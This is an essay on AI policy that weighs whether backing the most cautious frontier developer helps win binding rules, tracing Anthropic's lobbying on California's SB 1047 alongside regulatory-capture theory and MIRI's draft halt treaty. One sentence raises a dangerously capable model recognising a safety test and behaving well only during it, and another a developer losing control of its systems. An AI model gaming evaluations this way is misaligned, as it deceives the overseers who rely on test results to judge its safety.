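# How safety-focused AI developers have acted on binding regulation, and what it says about backing the most cautious one

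## The lesser-evil case and the rules pessimists want

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability reached so far. Only a few companies can afford to build one. Three of them, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), have described safety as part of their purpose. Joe Benton, who worked on Anthropic's safety team until late August 2026, points out in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that the chief executives of all three have said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

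Anthropic makes the strongest claim of the three. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier writes in *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults* (2026) that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, left OpenAI because he feared the company did not take the downsides of AI seriously enough. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic has pitched itself ever since as the more responsible of the leading developers.

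Some people who fear AI take little comfort from that. Pessimists, here, are people who think that alignment (getting an AI system to reliably pursue what its makers intend) is very hard, or that nobody will solve it in time, and who would therefore halt frontier AI or slow it sharply. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, is the best-known organisation that holds this view. Backing a company that builds frontier AI is no pessimist's first choice, but some, doubting that governments will ever agree on a halt, have considered supporting the most cautious developer as a lesser evil.

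### The argument and its premises

The lesser-evil case runs like this:

1. Somebody will build frontier AI, whatever any one company or group of critics does.
2. One developer is more careful than the rest.
3. Backing that developer (by working there, investing, buying its products or defending it in public) leads to better outcomes than opposing every developer alike.
4. Part of the improvement comes through policy. Legislators listen to a leading company, so a careful leader can win binding rules for the whole industry.

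Anthropic justifies its own existence in much the same way. In a statement that Frazier quotes, the company calls its work a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei writes that other companies can adopt Anthropic's safety techniques once it publishes them, and that they copy its practices to compete for staff. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and finds that those companies then take much more interest in it. Anthropic also argues for "appropriate societal guardrails". Amodei thinks these effects together can make the overall risk lower than if the company did not exist.

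Amodei admits that Anthropic influences its rivals most when it leads, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. He thinks the company's record vindicates the strategy anyway. Pessimists have more reason to doubt this, because losing time is the harm that worries them most.

The claim about policy is the best one to test against the record, because bills, letters and votes are public, while nobody can rerun history without Anthropic to check the others. It also matters more to a pessimist than to most people. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, explains why in his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* A careful company acting alone can use its lead over its rivals to do safety work, or it can drop out of the race. The first option gives it only as much time as its lead, and the second leaves its rivals racing. Someone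 who thinks alignment needs many more years will therefore gain little from one firm's caution and far more from a law that slows every firm.

Frazier, who is not a pessimist, agrees that Amodei's opinions on AI policy carry significant weight. He also advises some scepticism, because Anthropic's soaring valuation may influence those opinions. So the premise could fail because legislators ignore the company, or because they listen but the company asks for rules too weak to matter.

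### Bengio's advice to leave

In October, Yoshua Bengio (2026) gave the opposite advice in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, published online in Transformer. Bengio, who helped to found deep learning, the technique behind current AI, wrote the essay for researchers inside the companies. He grants that they have real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that the public lacks. But he thinks that safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with the main goal of shipping the next model. He rejects the argument, which he says every American developer makes, that it must win the race because only it will deploy the technology morally. He also does not expect enough regulation in time, "even while the companies ask for it".

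That last point bears directly on the premise about policy, because a developer could lobby for strict rules in good faith and still get them too late.

Bengio also has an interest of his own, since he founded LawZero, a Montreal non-profit trying to build AI that is safe by design, and he tells his readers that it is short of people like them. That doesn't prove him wrong, just as Anthropic's valuation doesn't prove Amodei wrong. The usual reply to him is that less conscientious people will take the jobs of those who leave. Benton reports that many safety researchers feel caught between that prospect and the risk of taking part in enormous harm themselves. Benton resolved the dilemma by leaving for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates the safety of AI companies' systems.

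The case for believing that "somebody will build it anyway" depends partly on what the builders expect of one another. Carlsmith gives an example with two rival countries. Suppose the chance of human extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) first, and 60% if the rival does. If the rival is certain to race, you should race too, because that lowers the risk and you prefer a world that your side shapes. Now suppose the chance falls to 10% if neither country races. If the rival holds back, racing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, and winning is probably not worth that. Each side then does best by matching the other, so mutual racing and mutual restraint are both stable, a situation game theorists call a stag hunt.

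The numbers are only illustrative, and Carlsmith warns that a single player who does not believe in the danger can break this pattern. Still, if the situation is roughly like this, a law that credibly restrains everyone could move the players from a stable outcome in which they race to one in which they hold back. Telling everyone that the race is inevitable pushes them toward racing.

### From disclosure to compute caps

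A binding rule is a legal duty backed by penalties, lawsuits or government orders. Plenty of AI policy is not binding. In late September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, so a company can ignore it without breaking the law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves".

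The mildest binding rule that pessimists ask for is disclosure. A disclosure law typically makes a developer publish a safety framework, a document that sets out the risks the company tests for and what it will do when a model shows them. California's SB 53, from 2025, is one such law. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, listed its gaps in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). The law has no robust requirement for outsiders to verify a company's commitments and sets no minimum standard for them. A company can drop a commitment by publishing a new policy.

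Audit laws are a step stricter, since an independent evaluator checks whether the company does what it has promised. Benton would also require the frameworks to meet a minimum standard. Without one, a company with an empty framework could pass an honest audit.

Blocking power goes further and lets the government stop or reverse the release of a model, but officials still have to notice the danger and act. Under licensing, a developer may not train or release certain models without permission, so those models are blocked even if officials do nothing. Carlsmith favours something close to licensing. He thinks it reasonable to forbid a company from proceeding until a neutral third party certifies that it has met clear safety standards, on evidence at least as detailed as regulators now expect for nuclear power or commercial flight.

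A compute cap forbids training runs that use more than a set number of arithmetic operations. The number at which a rule begins to apply is called a compute threshold, and American bills often set it at 10^26 operations. Lawmakers like this measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no finished model to test. The threshold alone doesn't determine how strict a law is, because crossing it may require a company to publish a document or may be a crime.

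Some politicians would skip the intermediate steps. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont said he would soon introduce legislation to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, according to Fortune.

### The draft halt agreement

A national ban would leave other countries free to carry on. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that if the United States paused alone, it might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on MIRI's Technical Governance Team wrote the draft, which the institute first published in November 2025. It is at the strict end of what pessimists want from law.

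Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states that bans all training above 10^24 operations. Training between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and anyone could train smaller models freely. The ban would start at a hundredth of the 10^26 threshold in American bills. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so the agreement would forbid new training at a scale companies had already reached. People could keep using existing models.

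Verification relies on monitoring hardware, because frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips that only a few firms can make. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to sit in a monitored facility. Counting operations is not enough on its own, because training methods keep improving. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed for a given level of capability falls to a third each year, so after two years a developer could reach the same level with a ninth of the computation and stay under a fixed cap. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods, which its authors call "normally a bad idea" but necessary in this case.

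MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that members could punish violations with sanctions and, as a last resort, with narrow cyber or military operations against the facility concerned. The halt might last for decades. Scher and colleagues concede that it would give up real benefits and the American lead and open some paths to authoritarian abuse, but they think a race to superintelligence would be worse. They also concede that the political will for a halt does not exist.

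### What weaker rules are worth to a pessimist

One reason to want weaker rules in the meantime is that they could reveal what happens inside AI companies. Benton doubts that the public will ever demand restraint while outsiders can't see frontier AI development, since a developer could lose control of its systems without anyone else knowing. Mandatory incident reports might provide the alarming evidence that persuades governments to act.

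Weaker rules can also prepare the way for stricter ones. In *What are the theories of change behind SB53 and the RAISE act?*, an online discussion of the California law and its New York counterpart, the original poster doubts that either will do much alone and asks whether they are symbolic, useful at the margin or groundwork. One commenter argues that they are groundwork because they establish large training runs as something to regulate and catastrophe as something to prevent, and stricter laws can follow once auditors learn to tell whether a model is dangerous. Such rules can gain time as well, and Carlsmith thinks that even limited or temporary restraint can make a significant difference. MIRI's own suggested path to a halt starts with smaller steps, chip tracking and limited information sharing between the United States and China, and moves on to advance notice of large training runs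 before anyone negotiates a limit.

Yet MIRI's position is not quite settled. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of the agreement, advises against taking smaller steps first, on the grounds that the situation is already out of hand and may not become much clearer before it is too late. Other pessimists worry that weak laws get in the way of stronger ones. Campaigning for a disclosure bill takes time away from campaigning for a ban, and legislators who have passed such a bill may feel that they have dealt with AI. Congress could also adopt a weak rule as the national standard and forbid states to go further. Test results might falsely reassure people if a dangerously capable model can recognise a test and behave well during it.

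There is little good evidence on whether small laws lead to larger ones or reduce support for them, so the lesser-evil case is hard to judge. If a developer wins a disclosure law, a pessimist who thinks politics has ten more years to act will see some value in it, but one who thinks it has only two will see almost none.

### How a bill becomes law

In California, a bill must pass both houses of the legislature, usually after committees in each have examined and amended it. The state Senate passed SB 53 by 37 votes to none, and an Assembly committee then took up an amended text in September 2025 (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). If the second house changes a bill, the first must agree to the changes before the bill goes to the governor, who can sign or veto it. The legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, but has not done so in more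 than forty years.

A veto can also reshape the next bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and immediately commissioned an expert report to guide future legislation. Senator Scott Wiener, who had introduced SB 1047, then introduced the weaker SB 53, which Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* called "watered-down".

Congress works in a similar way, with higher thresholds. The House and the Senate must pass identical text, and most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to end debate. The president can then sign or veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Any bill that has not passed when a two-year Congress ends has to start again. A halt by treaty would need the consent of two-thirds of the senators present.

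## What lobbying can show about a developer

A developer can try to shape a bill at each of those stages. It can testify before a committee, write to the governor, or give a legislator's staff a redrafted clause that few other people ever see. This lobbying matters to the lesser-evil case as a way to predict how the company would treat a rule that seriously limited its own business. Pessimists want rules of that kind, but laws like SB 53 require much less, so anyone judging a developer has to infer its response to strict rules from its conduct over milder ones.

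It is difficult to tell from a developer's lobbying whether its concern is sincere, because selfish reasons for supporting regulation often lead to the same public statements.

### Why companies sometimes want regulation

The economist George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) is the best-known account of the selfish reasons for companies to seek regulation. He argued that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry" and mainly benefits it. The state can compel people in ways no company can, and established firms profit when it uses that power against their competitors. Stigler thought firms would generally prefer such protection to cash, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who take a share of it. He gave the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines and had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its founding in 1938.

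Stigler tested the idea on trucks, which were taking short-haul freight from the railways by the early 1930s. Every state limited the size and weight of trucks. He found looser weight limits in states where the railways' average haul was longer, so trucks threatened them less. Limits were also looser where farms had more trucks and where the roads were better. The pattern fits railway influence, though a correlation across states can't show what any railway asked a legislator to do.

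Economists now call this regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that Stigler never used the phrase in his article. He allowed for exceptions, such as heavy taxes on whiskey, but an essay in the online magazine ProMarket on the article's fiftieth anniversary argues that he still overclaimed. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes economist Sam Peltzman's milder version, in which a rule can do good and still favour large firms. For example, drug companies must prove that a new medicine is safe and effective, and a large company can afford that much more easily than a small one.

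Bruce Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), explained how costly regulations find supporters. While reviewing proposed federal regulations in the 1970s, he was surprised to meet companies that feared he would get rid of costly ones. He compared the supporters of such regulations to those of laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, want them because they shut down the legal competition.

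The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies the "bootleggers and Baptists" theory to AI, treating safety fears as the "Baptist" justification for rules that established firms want for their own profit. Some of its examples fit the theory better than others. For instance, it cites proposals to let governments seize the assets of companies believed to be developing superintelligence, which would hurt the leading developers first.

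Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists are separate people with separate motives. A safety-focused developer may have both motives, since its staff can fear AI while its investors gain from rules that burden its rivals. As long as both motives favor the same rule, we can't tell from the developer's endorsement which one it would follow if they conflicted.

Even if a rule would cost a company money, the company may support it out of commercial self-interest. Kennard (2020), in *The Enemy of My Enemy*, argued that some firms lobby for climate laws that raise their own costs because they can gain market share if the laws raise their competitors' costs by more. The Colorado utility Xcel Energy opposed a renewable energy standard that voters approved in 2004, but then found that the standard hurt its biggest competitors, which ran older gas plants, much more than it hurt Xcel. By 2007 it was campaigning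 for a stricter standard. A developer with a large safety team could gain from expensive testing rules in the same way.

### Research on AI companies' influence

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives reasons to expect regulatory capture in AI: the technology changes quickly, a few firms hold most of the resources, and policymakers who know they lack expertise turn to those firms for it. Researchers have tried to find out how much capture has occurred, but they have studied the industry as a whole more than individual companies.

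For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. They spoke to congressional staff, academics and think-tank researchers, and did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Most of the experts worried that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and one of those, an economist, thought regulatory barriers to entry hardly mattered when a training run costs a billion dollars.

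That counts against the simplest account of regulatory capture, in which frontier developers back safety rules to keep out start-ups. The compute thresholds in American bills also count against it, because they exempt small developers. A former congressional staff member suggested a more plausible motive to Wei and colleagues: a large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that it avoids new costs while its competitors have to catch up. A pessimist would worry that the law then requires only what the company was willing to do anyway. Experts in 15 of the 17 interviews named agenda-setting as a channel of influence, and Wei and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2023 safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as one of the voluntary policies that could set the agenda for regulation.

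Still, most of the experts did not think companies had captured American AI policy by then, and some thought certain companies sincerely cared about public safety. These are informed impressions from a small group, and they predate all the major state laws on frontier AI.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, are much more critical. They sorted the tactics of industry and sympathetic governments into 27 types, searched 100 news articles for them and found 249 instances. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles they had collected themselves and 3% of the 75 they took from Reuters, so how often it appeared depended heavily on the source. Two people labelled each article. They initially chose exactly the same tactics for only 21 of the 100 articles, and settled their disagreements through discussion.

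Birhane and colleagues describe their work as interpretive and do not claim to measure how much capture occurs. One of their labels, "ethics washing", covers companies that pose as guardians of safety without taking meaningful action. Critics make this charge against safety-focused developers, but applying the label requires first deciding whether the company's actions are meaningful, which is the point in dispute.

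In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied 2,664 public comments that companies and others submitted to 40 federal consultations about AI. In comments of the same length, universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, which is not what one would expect if companies were trying to overwhelm officials with technical material. Tran and colleagues therefore find little support for the idea that public comments alone let companies capture regulators. They add that the industry has enormous advantages elsewhere, including in lobbying and the media. They also repeat a warning from the political scientist Daniel Carpenter that a rule can match a group's wishes without that group having captured the regulator.

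Private lobbying leaves a thinner record. In *Generative Influence*, the advocacy group Public Citizen counted more than 3,500 federal lobbyists, a quarter of the total, who reported working on AI, data centres or autonomous vehicles. Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026) reported from the same analysis that the number who named data centres rose from 78 in 2023 to 406 in 2025. Federal lobbyists have to disclose the subjects they worked on but not which side they took, so the counts can't establish that this surge has stifled federal regulation, as Public Citizen believes.

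### Four questions to ask of each episode

To judge a single developer, one has to look at what it did about particular rules. Four questions help to separate sincere support from self-interest:

1. Did the rule bind the developer, or mainly its rivals?
2. Did it require more than the developer already did?
3. Did the developer's private lobbying match its public statements?
4. Did its position hold when the rule came close to passing?

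A company gives up little by supporting a rule that applies only to others. Limits on selling advanced chips to China, for instance, bind chipmakers and hold back Chinese competitors, so an American developer might want them for commercial reasons as well as for safety. Xcel's reversal shows that it also matters how a rule's costs compare across companies. Support for a rule reveals the most about a developer when the rule would cost it more than it would cost its rivals.

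A company gives up little by supporting a law that requires what it already does, though it would lose the option to stop. For example, a company that publishes a safety framework voluntarily would have to keep publishing one. Under a law like SB 53, that loss is small because the company could still rewrite the framework.

Wei and colleagues note press reports that many companies that publicly support AI regulation are much less supportive in private. Outsiders usually learn of this through leaks or released letters, so finding no contradiction is only weak evidence that a company is consistent. A company may also ask privately for weaker wording in good faith. After the veto of SB 1047, for example, it could believe that only a narrower bill had a chance. It helps to know whether the company would have been willing to explain its amendments in public.

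Timing matters because a company loses almost nothing by supporting a bill that is certain to fail or certain to pass. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, analysed this kind of problem in a 2023 brief on costly signals, which are statements or actions whose sender loses something by failing to follow through. A public pledge is one example, because breaking it damages the company's reputation. Other signals cost money at the start or for years, as regular outside verification would. CSET cautions that companies and governments may think about such costs differently, so observers can misread the signals.

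Firms can also shift from opposing rules to supporting them over several rounds of policymaking, as Vormedal and Meckling (2023) describe for climate politics in *How foes become allies*. A company's first response to a bill may therefore be a poor predictor of its final position. The most useful evidence comes from the weeks when its support or opposition could change the result.

Some acts would be hard to explain by self-interest alone, such as a developer opposing an exemption written for its own benefit, publishing the amendments it asks for in private, or continuing to support a bill after legislators add a clause that would delay its next model. Opposition to a costly rule is harder to interpret, because even a sincere company may reject one that it thinks would not work.

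### A worked example

Under Bayes' theorem, how much an act should change an observer's mind depends on how much more likely a developer that will push for costly rules is to do it than one that will not. The numbers here are illustrative and assume the observer starts at even odds.

| What the developer does | Chance if it will push for costly rules | Chance if it will not | Belief after this act alone |
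|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses a rule it already meets | 0.9 | 0.7 | about 56% |
| Publicly backs government power to block its own models | 0.6 | 0.2 | 75% |
| Privately circulates a weaker text | 0.2 | 0.6 | 25% |

The endorsement raises the probability that a developer is of the first kind only from 50% to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.7), or about 56%, because most companies of either kind would endorse a rule they already meet. But a developer of the first kind is three times as likely as one of the second to support a power to block its own models, and a third as likely to circulate a weaker text.

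The observer combines the acts by multiplying their ratios: 0.9/0.7 for the endorsement, 3 for the public support and 1/3 for the private text. The last two cancel out, so an observer who began at 50% ends at about 56%, the same as after seeing only the endorsement. Someone who began at 20% would end at about 24%.

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the acts are independent for a given kind of developer, which can easily be false. Suppose a company that doesn't want costly rules publicly backs blocking power mainly when it plans to weaken the text in private. Among such companies, the chance of circulating a weaker text after public support might be 0.9 instead of 0.6. The same three acts would then leave belief at about 46%, because the public support was partly cover for the private lobbying.

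Repeated endorsements lead to a similar mistake. An observer who treated five endorsements of mild rules as independent evidence would raise their belief from 50% to 78%, higher than after a single act of support for blocking power. But all five might come from one decision to endorse any rule that matches what the company already does, in which case the last four add almost no evidence.

A developer's character can also change, which the calculation doesn't account for. A company that would have accepted a costly rule in 2023 may refuse one three years later, when it has more investors to satisfy and more revenue to lose, so older evidence should count for less.

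## California's SB 1047 and enforcement before harm

SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, is a good first case because it would have bound Anthropic as well as its rivals, and because Anthropic lobbied over it while the outcome was still open. Both of the company's letters about the bill are public, as are the versions of the bill from before and after the first letter.

### What the bill required

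Anthropic was responding to the 3 July 2024 version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), which applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. A model had to pass both thresholds, so if computing prices fell enough for a start-up to train a model with more than 10^26 operations for less than $100 million, the bill would not cover it. The bill also covered new versions of covered models if a developer fine-tuned (further trained) them with at least 3 × 10^25 operations.

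The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They also included harm on the same scale caused by a model that acted with little human supervision, if its actions would be crimes for a person. The bill also covered any other harm of similar severity.

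Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft and be able to shut it down completely. It also had to write a "safety and security protocol", which resembles the safety frameworks that companies publish voluntarily. The difference is that the bill required the protocol to give "reasonable assurance" that a developer who followed it would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm. The protocol also had to specify which tests and results would be good enough. A developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk, but it judged that risk itself and did not need a licence.

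The bill would have created a state office, the Frontier Model Division, to receive the protocols, issue guidance and, from 2027, update the compute threshold. It would have required a senior executive to certify compliance each year under penalty of perjury. Companies would have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2028, hire an outside auditor every year. Employees and contractors could have taken concerns to the attorney general or the labor commissioner, including concerns about a dangerous model, even if no law had been broken.

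The attorney general could sue over any violation, even before anyone had been hurt. From 2026, a court could fine the developer up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model that only just met the cost threshold, the maximum fines were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

### What Anthropic asked for and what it got

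On 23 July Anthropic (2024) sent a letter headed "Support if Amended" to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee. The company said it did not support the bill as it stood. It promised to support the bill if legislators made all the changes it requested, and said it "may or may not" support the bill if they made only some.

Anthropic wanted to keep what it called the bill's safety core. Developers would have to publish a protocol and be honest about it, but the state would not decide what the protocol contained. If a poor protocol materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability even if someone else had misused the model.

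Wiener amended the bill on 15 August. He said the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account, according to the Los Angeles Times article *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin also credits conversations with academics, open-source developers and the rest of the industry. Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill. The table compares the July text with Anthropic's requests and with the final text that the California Legislature passed.

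| Provision | Text of 3 July | Anthropic's request | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines before harm | For any violation | Only for failing to write, publish or follow a protocol, for lying about it, or for an imminent catastrophic risk | Only for an imminent risk to public safety |
| Court orders before harm | Only for an imminent risk; could include deleting the model | The same limits as for fines; secure storage instead of deletion | No such limit; no mention of deletion |
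| Standard of safety | "Reasonable assurance" | No state standard for protocols; their quality counts after a catastrophe | "Reasonable care", with the protocol's quality as one factor |
| Frontier Model Division | Created | Abolish it; let an existing agency raise the threshold | Abolished; an existing agency updates thresholds, issues guidance and sets binding rules for audits |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2028 | None listed | Yearly from 2026 |
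| Protocols | Sent to the Division | Publish a redacted version | Published with redactions; full text to the attorney general on request |
| Penalty of perjury | Yes | Remove | Removed |
| Uniform public prices for models and computing | Required | Remove | Removed |
| Fine-tuned models | Covered from 3 × 10^25 operations | Covered from $10 million or 10% of the original cost, whichever is greater | Covered from 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million |
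| Checks on large cloud customers | Required | Remove | Kept |
| Whistleblowers | Broad protection, including contractors | Employees only, and only for false statements or breaches of the protocol | Broad protection kept; fewer duties for contractors' firms |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Catch-all for other grave harms | Included | Remove | Kept |

In *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*, Zeff (2024) credited the changes to Anthropic's advice. The title's word "weakens" is fair with respect to fines, where the final text gave developers more than Anthropic had asked for. A company that published no protocol could have faced a court order, but no fine unless its violation caused harm or an imminent risk.

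The final text did, however, broaden the attorney general's power to seek court orders. The July text allowed them only over a model that had already done harm or posed an imminent threat. The final text dropped that condition, so the attorney general could ask a judge to enforce any part of the act before anyone was hurt. As Calvin points out, California judges grant such orders only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, so they would still have been hard to obtain. The final text also brought the audits forward by two years.

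The change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" was not on Anthropic's list, although its proposed liability clause used the second phrase. Reasonable care is the usual standard in negligence cases, and it means doing what a reasonable person would have done in the same position. Under the July text, reasonable assurance did not mean certainty, but a developer still needed grounds to think that its model would be safe enough. A developer could take reasonable care and still end up with a dangerous model. Under the final text, a court would also have considered how the developer's protocol compared with those of its competitors. If pessimists are right about alignment, no developer could have honestly given reasonable assurance about a very powerful model, but any developer that kept up with the industry might have been judged to have taken reasonable care.

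### Suing before a disaster and suing after one

Suppose a developer checks whether its new model can help someone make a dangerous virus, but uses a test too crude to detect the danger. Under the July text, the attorney general could have argued that this protocol gave no reasonable assurance and sued for a fine immediately. Under Anthropic's proposal, the developer could have kept the crude test unless a catastrophe was imminent. If a terrorist later used the model to start an epidemic, a court would have counted the crude test against the developer when deciding whether it had to pay. The proposal was meant to make the developer improve the test voluntarily to avoid that risk.

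Anthropic had serious reasons for preferring this. Developers know more about their models than officials do, and in 2024 nobody had established which precautions worked. Anthropic's leaders spent months writing the company's own framework, then found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. A state agency that had never built a frontier model could easily have required the wrong precautions and locked the industry into them.

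Liability deters a company only up to the amount it can lose. If a hypothetical company worth $20 billion has a model with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $10 billion, and society would benefit from spending up to that much to remove the risk. But a court can take no more than the company has, so the company's own expected loss is 1% of $20 billion, or $200 million, and fear of liability gives it no reason to spend more than that. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap, although an insurer's funds are also limited.

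The threat of lawsuits would not deter a developer from causing a disaster that killed everyone, since nobody would be left to sue. A developer that believed in the danger would still want to avoid it, but the law would not strengthen that motive. Anthropic thought its approach should appeal to honest sceptics of catastrophic risk, because it would let them decline to guard against risks they did not believe in, "at their own peril". A pessimist would object that everyone would share the peril, and that the developers who don't believe in it most need a law.

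Enforcement before harm also has limits. Officials must be able to recognise unsafe practices, and a company that has spent $100 million on training might pay a $10 million fine rather than comply. For a pessimist, the most valuable parts of SB 1047 were probably the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models and the power to ask a court to enforce it. Both survived the amendments, although the final text defined the developer's duties in terms of care.

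### Who supported the amended bill

In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Amodei wrote that Anthropic believed the amended bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs" but was not certain of this (Anthropic, 2024). He described the new text as halfway between the original and the version his company had proposed. He thought companies like his could manage the compliance burden, and he doubted that Congress would act in time. He still objected to the remaining forms of enforcement before harm, and called the attorney general's power to seek court orders "a vector for overreach". He also worried that the binding rules for auditors could distract from safety if the state handled them badly.

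Campus Technology interpreted this as support in *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation*. That seems right, although Amodei never asked Newsom to sign the bill.

OpenAI opposed the bill on the same day. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that rules for frontier models should come from the federal government because they involve national security, and that the bill could drive engineers out of California. OpenAI (2024) pointed to federal bills it supported, including one to give congressional backing to the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision of his bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That is nearly true, although Kwon did object to giving state agencies responsibility for weapons risks. He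 proposed no amendments, and his main argument would have applied to almost any state law on frontier safety.

Local News Matters reported that Google told lawmakers the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, and that Meta told them it would deter innovation. Meta had a particular reason to fear liability for what other people did with its models, because it releases their weights (the numbers a model learns in training) for anyone to download and modify. In a coalition letter of 23 August, published by the technology trade association CCIA (2024), opponents wrote that the amendments failed to address "the vast majority" of their core concerns.

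Some of the opposition came from Wiener's own party. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California urged Newsom to veto the bill on 15 August. Four days later, the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged that the amendments had improved the bill but still found substantial problems.

The bill had support inside the industry. Elon Musk, whose company xAI was building frontier models, wrote on X on 26 August that California should probably pass it. In September about 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a statement in favour, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). The signatories had a stake in the bill's whistleblower protections, but those still working at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta were also publicly contradicting their employers.

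### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Senator Scott Wiener's office reported in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* that the Assembly passed the final text by 49 votes to 15. His office then announced that the Senate had passed it by 29 to 9. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

Newsom (2024) objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to regulate. He argued that size and cost are poor measures of danger because a small specialised model might be at least as dangerous as a large one, and that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that the bill ignored where people used a model, so a large model would have to meet strict standards even for basic tasks, whether or not it handled sensitive data or made critical decisions. He wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading.

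He thought a state law might be justified if Congress did nothing, and he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. On the second point, he was closer to supporters of pre-harm enforcement than to those who wanted to rely on liability.

### Two accounts of Anthropic's role

Critics who wanted a strong bill saw Anthropic's conduct as a warning. In one online discussion of the July letter, *What's the evidence that this document is real / written by Anthropic?*, a commenter called the proposal to replace pre-harm enforcement with deterrence particularly concerning. On the critics' reading, the most safety-minded developer used its credibility to remove the state's power to punish unsafe practices before they caused harm. It got much of what it wanted, then gave the bill only a hedged letter when Newsom was deciding whether to sign it.

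Amodei answered this criticism in a long post on X in early December 2026, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng) translated in full in *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026). He writes that Anthropic concluded early on that Newsom would almost certainly veto the bill unless at least one large AI company became at least neutral. Anthropic did not count as large because it had only about 500 employees at the time. He adds that the large companies disliked this bill far more than most legislation, and he is fairly sure the original version never had a chance of becoming law.

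Amodei looked for a compromise, and says he spent many hours a day on it for several weeks. He read the bill repeatedly, asked other companies what worried them, and studied how regulation had worked in other industries. He also read public choice economics, which applies economic reasoning to politics, to test the charge of regulatory capture, and decided that critics were misapplying the field to AI. He drafted several alternative structures for the bill, discussed them with its sponsors, and wrote most of the July letter. Anthropic then tried to persuade other companies to soften their opposition. Amodei believes it nearly succeeded, but the companies decided that even the amended bill was too strict, and Anthropic would not concede more. He also phoned Newsom to repeat the company's position. He says that Anthropic was pressured from both sides, and that one investor made "mafia-style"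 threats to get it to oppose the bill outright.

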